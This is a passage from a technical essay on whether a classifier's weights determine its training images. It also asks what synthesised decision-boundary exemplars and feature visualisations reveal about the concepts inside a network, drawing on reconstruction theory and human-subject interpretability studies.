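The distance was small in every case. For both classifiers, noise reproduced the weights better than the training images did, so choosing the set with the smallest distance would have selected noise.

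Runkel and colleagues also varied the starting images in Buzaglo and colleagues' method. Random noise of a standard size gave at most three images that looked even somewhat natural. Carefully scaled noise gave better results, including five convincing images. Four of these were among the ten reconstructions closest to a real training image, but the fifth ranked 51st, and nobody could have picked it out without the training set. Starting from other CIFAR-10 images mostly returned those same images, but it recovered one real training image.

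### When the weights do identify the images

In some cases, weights can still determine their training images. In *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025) studied networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training changes only the second. They prove that if the number of trained weights is much larger than the number of training images times the number of values per image, only images close to the training images can produce the same feature space. In a test with 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of 3,072 values each, the reconstruction error fell sharply once the number of weights reached about 307,200, the product of those two numbers. With ten times as many weights, they recovered every picture.

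Iurada and colleagues make assumptions that exclude the splits described above. They assume that the attacker knows the length of every input (the square root of the sum of its squared values) and uses exactly as many candidates as there are training images. In the two-point example, a positive point on the margin has a first coordinate of 2. If its length must also be 2, its second coordinate must be zero, which rules out (2,t) for any other t. A random first layer also responds to every direction in the input space, whereas the first layer at a KKT point responds only to directions spanned by the training images. Even so, with ReLU the search sometimes returned the negative of a training image, so some ambiguity remains.

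Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, calculate how wide such a network must be for the images to be recoverable with high probability. They also assume inputs of known length, and their guarantee applies only if the search finds the best possible solution. If the images lie in a subspace with few dimensions and the search stays inside it, a much narrower network is enough. Refael and colleagues use the same property of the data to prove that reconstruction can fail. Whether this property makes the images easier or harder to recover depends on whether the person searching knows the subspace.

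More generally, *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (Wynne, 2025) proves that the features of the training data an attacker can recover depend on the features the model uses. In the two-point example, the weights show how the classes differ along the first coordinate but contain no information about t.

### The count for ResNet-50

The stationarity condition gives one equation for each of ResNet-50's 25.6 million weights. Each image adds 150,528 pixel values and a multiplier as unknowns, so the unknowns outnumber the equations once a set contains more than about 170 images.

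A set with one image for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes has about 150.5 million unknowns. If such a set matches the weights exactly, we would normally expect about 125 million independent ways to change the images slightly and still match the weights. The other conditions, dual feasibility and correct classification, reduce this freedom very little because they are inequalities, which small changes to an image do not usually violate.

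With fewer than 170 images, the search can only find an approximate solution, and many image sets may fit about equally well. Augmentation makes an exact solution unlikely even with 1,000 images, because each set of altered copies adds 25.6 million equations but no unknowns.

The law of Iurada and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion for the full training set. A million ImageNet photographs contain about 150 billion values, nearly 6,000 times the number of weights. Their proof does not cover ResNet-50, but if the law holds even roughly for that network, the weights cannot identify all the training images.

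If many of ResNet-50's equations repeat the same information, which nobody has checked, even more image sets would fit.

### How the starting noise and the prior choose an image

The two-point example also shows how a search reaches one solution rather than another. Suppose it starts with two positive candidates at (2,5) and (2,1), with both multipliers fixed at ¼ and the negative point at (0,0). The first coordinates already match the classifier's first weight. The second coordinates give ¼·(5 + 1) = 1.5, but the classifier's second weight is 0, so gradient descent lowers both by the same amount until they cancel. The search ends at (2,2) and (2,−2). Starting from (2,9) and (2,1) would have led to (2,4) and (2,−4). The gap between the candidates never changes, so the starting noise alone determines it.

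An image prior removes this dependence by determining which solution is found. A small penalty on large values would bring both points to (2,0), while a prior that favoured second coordinates of 3 and −3 would bring them to (2,3) and (2,−3). Either way, the points would look tidy and consistent from run to run, but their second coordinates would come entirely from the prior.

DSVs depend on both influences. The total variation penalty and the random augmentations favour some shapes over others, and parts of the starting image can remain in the result. In the yacht photograph that Lee and colleagues relabelled "scarf" and edited, the sea and sky stayed in place. A viewer can see that they came from the photograph and not from anything the classifier learned about scarves. In a DSV made from noise, a viewer can't easily tell which parts came from the noise.

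### The resemblance to selected training images

Lee and colleagues could reply that their synthesised DSVs resemble the training images with the largest multipliers. They take this to mean that synthesis revives training data near the decision boundary. The resemblance would be surprising if the conditions barely constrained the images.

The reply is partly convincing, because the search had no access to the training images, so any similarity beyond what the label and the priors would produce must come from the weights. The similarity suggests that the search, with its priors, tends to find solutions that resemble real pictures of the class. But Lee and colleagues also write that the synthesised images do not copy the features of specific pictures, so the resemblance must be general, and any two pictures of deer have a good deal in common. It would be more useful to test whether a DSV is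 closer to the selected deer than to deer chosen at random.

Even a close match would not show which features the classifier uses. If every deer and horse in the training set stood on grass, the selected images would show grass, and the synthesised ones might too. But the grass would cancel in the stationarity sum, like the second coordinate of (2,5) and (0,5). Agreement between the two kinds of DSV is evidence that the synthesised images look like the training data, which is a weaker claim than saying they explain the classifier.

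### Finding the features that the weights require

A feature that the weights require should appear however the search begins, so the simplest check is to repeat the search many times. For example, researchers could synthesise deer from 20 samples of starting noise and ask viewers who don't know the labels to count how many images have antlers. If 18 do, antlers depend little on the noise. If only four do, and the other 16 have similar stationarity losses to those four, the search can meet its conditions about as well without antlers.

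Repeating the search with the same prior cannot reveal what the prior contributes, so the 20 runs should be repeated with a different prior, such as an untrained convolutional network in place of the total variation penalty, and with different augmentations. As a further control, the same procedure can be run on a network with random weights. That network has learned nothing, so any shapes that still appear come from the procedure. Only features that persist across starting points and priors, and are absent from the control, are good candidates for an explanation.

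Researchers could also test one feature directly by erasing the antlers from a finished DSV, holding those pixels fixed, and letting the search adjust all the other pixels and the multipliers. A viewer should check that the search has not drawn new antlers elsewhere. If the stationarity loss returns to its earlier value, the weights do not require antlers in that set of images. If the loss stays clearly higher, and erasing an equally large patch of background has no such effect, the antlers carry information about the weights.

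## What a boundary image says about the concepts inside a network

Someone who sees antlers in several deer exemplars may conclude that the network has learned about antlers. That could mean three different things:

- Sensitivity: adding or removing antlers changes the network's deer score.
- Reliance: the network uses antlers to classify ordinary photographs of deer.
- Representation: a hidden unit, or a direction in a hidden layer (a weighted combination of its units), stands for antlers.

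Reliance on a feature requires sensitivity to it, but otherwise a network can have any one of sensitivity, reliance and representation without the others. If a purple stripe raises the deer score but occurs in no photograph, the network is sensitive to the stripe without relying on it. If a hidden unit responds to antlers but every later layer gives it a weight of zero, the network represents antlers, but that unit has no effect on the score.

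A boundary exemplar alone can only suggest that the network is sensitive to a feature. If an exemplar has antlers and the network classifies it as a deer, the antlers may be responsible, but so may the background or patterns too faint to see. Another run of the search might also meet the same conditions without producing antlers. Editing one feature at a time, with controls, can establish sensitivity. Showing that the network relies on antlers requires a comparison on ordinary photographs, such as its accuracy on deer with and without them. Showing that it represents antlers requires measurements inside the network.

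### Different networks with the same boundary

A network's decision boundary depends only on the scores it gives each input. Two networks that compute the same scores therefore have the same boundary, even if their hidden layers differ.

Suppose three non-negative measurements describe an animal: antlers a, a deer-like body b and a mane m. Network A has one hidden unit for each measurement. Network B has one unit that responds to the sum a + b and another that responds to m. Both compute the deer score minus the horse score as a + b − m, so an animal with a = 0.2, b = 0.5 and m = 0.7 is on the boundary of both. A search that uses only scores and input gradients would therefore produce the same images from both networks.

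Network B nevertheless has no unit or direction for antlers. Its hidden layer takes the same values for an animal with large antlers and a slightly deer-like body as for one with small antlers and a very deer-like body. Network A can still recognise deer by their bodies after its antler unit is switched off, but network B cannot recognise deer at all without its deer unit.

Two networks can agree on photographs and still differ on synthesised images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated this with feature visualisations, which are images made by activation maximisation for a class or a hidden unit. They altered Inception-V1 so that its visualisations showed unrelated pictures of their choice, while its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They consider such deliberate deception unlikely in practice and offer the result as a proof of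 concept. The result matters for boundary exemplars because a synthesised image may be far from any photograph, and the network may behave differently there than in ordinary use.

### What the weights add

The DSV search uses more than the scores, because the stationarity condition involves every weight. In principle, the search can therefore distinguish network A from network B.

Suppose the training images are a deer with only antlers, at (1,0,0); a deer with only a body, at (0,1,0); and a horse, at (0,0,1). If every non-zero weight in network A is 1 or −1, the three images satisfy all four KKT conditions with multipliers of 1, counting a ReLU with an input of exactly zero as switched off. They also satisfy the conditions for network B if its deer unit has two incoming weights of 0.84 and an outgoing weight of 1.19, with multipliers of 0.71 for the two deer.

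If a single deer at (½,½,0) replaces the two deer, network B still meets the conditions, with a multiplier of 1.41. Network A does not, because the new image activates both of its deer units. Stationarity would then require the antler unit to have an incoming weight for bodies, which it does not have. An exact solution containing the combined deer would therefore rule out network A. A solution with the two separate deer would fit both networks, so it would not distinguish between them.

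Stationarity thus gives some information about which features switch on the same hidden units, but three things limit its use. The first is that the combined deer rules out network A only if it fits the weights exactly, and a handful of DSVs cannot fit a large network's weights exactly.

Changes that have nothing to do with concepts can also affect the stationarity condition. Doubling the incoming weight of network A's antler unit to 2 and halving its outgoing weight to ½ leaves every score unchanged, and the unit still responds only to antlers. But no set of deer images satisfies stationarity any more, because the incoming weight would require the antler values, weighted by their multipliers, to add up to 4, while the outgoing weight would require them to add up to ¼. Training can leave such imbalances, as it did in the two-weight network that started from 2 and 1.

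Finally, the condition does not determine which unit does what, because swapping two hidden units along with their weights reorders the equations without changing their solutions. Someone with the weights can learn more about a unit by feeding images to the network and recording when the unit responds.

### Three readings of the antlers

Antlers in a deer exemplar have at least three possible explanations. The network may detect antlers, or it may detect thin branching edges, which antlers have. Or it may use something that usually accompanies antlers in the training photographs, such as a grassy background, while the antlers appear in the exemplar only because they were common in the data.

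Correlated features cause similar problems in visualisations of hidden units. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, point out that a unit for an animal's facial feature may be active at the same time as channels for grass, because most animal photographs are taken outdoors. They traced the output of an ear-detecting unit in a ResNet-50 back through the network and found that only the ear channels contributed to it, although other channels feeding into the unit responded strongly to the background. A visualisation that reproduces every active channel would include the background.

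Edits can separate the three readings, because each predicts a different pattern of changes in the deer score.

| Edit to a photograph | If the network detects antlers | If it detects thin branching edges | If it uses the grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase a deer's antlers | Falls | Falls | Hardly changes |
| Draw bare twigs on the head of a deer without antlers | Hardly changes | Rises | Hardly changes |
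| Give it broad, flat antlers like a moose's | Rises | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| Replace the grass with a plain surface | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Falls |

A network may well use all three features to some degree, so the useful result is the average change over many photographs. CIFAR-10 is also poorly suited to this test because its pictures are only 32 pixels wide. At that size, twigs and antlers may look the same even to a person, so the first two readings may be equivalent for a network trained only on such pictures.

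None of these edits shows how the network represents antlers. An experiment for that would have four steps:

1. Record a hidden layer's values for photographs of deer with and without antlers, matched for background and pose. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a candidate direction v.
2. Measure how strongly new pictures of antlers, twigs and grass point along v. If twigs score as highly as antlers, v stands for branching edges.
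3. Remove the direction by replacing the layer's values h with h − (h·v)v, then test the network on ordinary photographs. Removing random directions, and other directions that affect the scores about as much, would serve as controls.
4. Synthesise deer exemplars again from the altered network, starting from the same noise, and ask viewers who do not know which network made which image to count the antlers.

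Step 3 is necessary because a layer can contain information that later layers never use. This step would also distinguish network A from network B. In network A, the direction is the antler unit, and removing it affects only how the network recognises antlers. In network B, comparing animals with and without antlers would identify the deer unit, and removing that unit would also ruin the network's accuracy on deer without antlers.

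Before step 4, the next layer's weights need the same adjustment, because their components along v no longer affect any score. No image could reproduce those components, so they would add a fixed mismatch to the stationarity loss.

If the antlers vanish from the exemplars and accuracy falls mainly on antlered deer, the direction affects both the exemplars and the network's ordinary classification. If the antlers vanish but accuracy stays the same, the exemplars showed a feature the network hardly needs for classification. If the antlers remain, the network may represent them in several directions, or they may come from the image prior. Lee and colleagues did not examine hidden layers, so any of these explanations could apply to the antlers in their images.

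### Features that people cannot see

All three readings assume that the important feature is visible, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues showed that it need not be in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, and call it useful if the number correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if it stays correlated even when an adversary can alter every image slightly, and non-robust if such alterations can destroy or reverse the correlation.

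"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether networks can learn from non-robust features alone. It gave each CIFAR-10 training picture a random class, altered the picture very slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and then labelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a cat might now have the label "ship". A new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of the original test pictures, which had their normal labels. The same kind of network reached 95.3% when trained on the original training set, and guessing would give 10%.

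In a stricter version, each class had a fixed replacement, so all pictures of cats, for example, were labelled as ships. A network that learned the visible features of these pictures would call a test picture of a cat a ship, so those features could only lower its accuracy. The trained network still classified 43.7% of test pictures correctly. On a simplified version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random replacements and 64.4% with fixed ones.

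These results show that faint patterns contain information about the classes and that networks readily learn it. They are less direct evidence that networks rely on these patterns, since they do not measure how much of an ordinary network's 95.3% accuracy depends on them. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on the stricter set. Those that learned most from it were also most easily fooled by alterations designed for a different network, a ResNet-50. This suggests that separately trained networks pick up similar patterns.

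*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) mentions that people may miss these features because human eyesight is too coarse or because they cannot grasp a fine pattern spread over a whole image. Magnifying an exemplar or raising its contrast might help in the first case but not in the second.

The image priors and random shifts of the DSV method make non-robust features harder to find. Ilyas and colleagues warn that such priors hide features that an ordinary network uses. They conclude that explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network as long as the network relies on non-robust features. Lee and colleagues' experiment, in which a barely visible DSV changed a photograph's class, is consistent with this conclusion.

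### Can people predict a network's behaviour from synthesised images?

Whether an explanation helps people predict what the network will do is a better test than whether it looks convincing. Much of the evidence comes from one group of researchers in Tübingen, who tested feature visualisations of hidden units. Boundary exemplars are a different kind of image, so these results serve only as a warning and as a model for similar tests.

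In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants images that strongly or weakly activated one channel of Inception-V1, then asked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time after viewing synthetic images and 92% after viewing photographs, while guessing would give 50%. They also answered more confidently with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster.

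In a second experiment with 23 people, those familiar with such networks did no better than the others. When participants saw only one reference image, their accuracy was 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. The task was also easy by design, because the two photographs came from the extremes of the channel's range.

Photographs might have had the advantage because the images that participants judged were also photographs. Supporters of synthetic images also claim that these images isolate the cause of a response. Photographs of dogs' eyes, for example, nearly always include the rest of the face, so a viewer cannot tell whether a unit detects the eyes or the rest of the face.

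Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim with 323 online participants. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a grey-looking square of average colour over a different place. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Accuracy was 67% with synthetic reference images and 66% to 67% with photographs or mixtures of the two. People who saw no reference images scored 60%, presumably because they could often guess correctly by choosing the copy that left the main object visible.

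This design could test the claim about antlers. One group of viewers would see DSVs labelled "deer", another would see ordinary deer photographs and a third would see nothing. Everyone would compare two copies of a new deer photograph, one with a patch over the antlers and one with a patch of the same size elsewhere, and predict which copy the network gives the higher deer score. If the DSVs explain the network well, the first group should predict correctly most often.

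Larger or newer networks have not made the synthetic images more useful. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did in every network tested with both. Synthetic images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped significantly more than those from an ordinary one, but photographs still helped far more. Accuracy with photographs was about 80%, and it fell sharply when the test pictures were less extreme.

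### Whether the network processes the images normally

An exemplar could also mislead because the network processes it differently from a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with feature visualisations of the classes in an unaltered Inception-V1. At each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations for a visualisation and those for photographs of the same class. They scaled the result so that 1 was the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 was that between photographs of different classes.

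The result was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network. In many of those layers, the activations for cat photographs were about as similar to those for cat visualisations as to those for photographs of flowers or pizzas. Similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues recommend running this check on every new visualisation method. It would be easy to run on DSVs. Passing it would not prove them reliable, but failing it would undermine any claim that they explain how the network handles photographs.

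They also prove that a function's highest and lowest points, and its values there, are not in general enough to predict its values elsewhere. This holds for neural networks and even for linear functions of two or more inputs. In the winter-deer example, the body support vector machine is 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 1 and the antler machine is 0.4x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 1, where x₁ measures the body and x₂ the antlers. If both measurements range from 0 to 2, both machines have their highest score, 1.4, at (2,2) and their lowest, −1, at (0,0). Activation maximisation therefore returns the same picture for both, although the body machine classifies a winter deer at (2,0) as a deer and the antler machine classifies it as a horse.

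Boundary points do distinguish these machines. Without antlers, the body machine's boundary is at a body value of 1.25. The antler machine has no boundary point without antlers in the allowed range, because even at the largest body value, 2, its boundary is at an antler value of 0.25. This is an advantage of boundary images over maximised ones, but it is much weaker in a deep network, where the boundary curves and a few points on it do not determine the rest.

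### Clearer images since 2025

Newer methods have mainly improved how the images look. VITAL adjusts an image until its activations in several layers are distributed similarly to those of real reference pictures, instead of maximising a score. For a class, the reference pictures are chosen at random from that class. Görgün and colleagues report that its images were more understandable than those from earlier methods, both in a study with human participants and on several automatic measures. This included images for recent architectures, on which the earlier methods produced repetitive patterns.

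The reference pictures are also a reason for caution. If most photographs of deer in the reference set have antlers, VITAL pushes the image towards the activations antlers cause, whether or not the class score depends on them. VITAL can weight activations by their relevance to the target, which should reduce this problem, but the result then depends on how relevance is estimated. A VITAL image might also do well on Geirhos and colleagues' check partly because VITAL matches activations directly. Görgün and colleagues raise a similar concern about methods that use an image generator, where it is unclear which parts of the picture come from the network and which from the generator.

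Carnemolla and colleagues asked 100 online participants to compare images from DEXTER and from an earlier diffusion-based method with heat maps showing which parts of real pictures mattered to the classifier. Participants more often found DEXTER's images similar in meaning and context, and the earlier method's similar in shape, texture and colour. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032). However, participants only judged resemblance and did not have to predict the classifier's answers.

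### What exemplars are good for

Despite these criticisms, boundary exemplars can suggest something about a whole class, and making them requires no training data. Photographs worked better than synthetic images in the human studies, but someone who has a classifier's weights and not its private medical scans can't use such photographs. For that person, the relevant comparison is between synthetic images and no images. Synthetic images raised accuracy from near chance to 82% in the study by Borowski and colleagues, but only from 60% to 67% in the occlusion test.

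Exemplars can also suggest features that nobody had thought to test. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore rather than to confirm, and the same advice applies to boundary exemplars. If an exemplar suggests that the network uses antlers but the edits have no effect, only one experiment has been wasted.

A feature missing from the list is a bigger problem, because nobody tests for one that no exemplar shows. A partial remedy is to remove every listed feature from a set of photographs and see how well the network recognises them. If it still recognises most deer after an editor has erased the antlers, replaced the background and reshaped the ears, it must be using something that nobody noticed in the exemplars.
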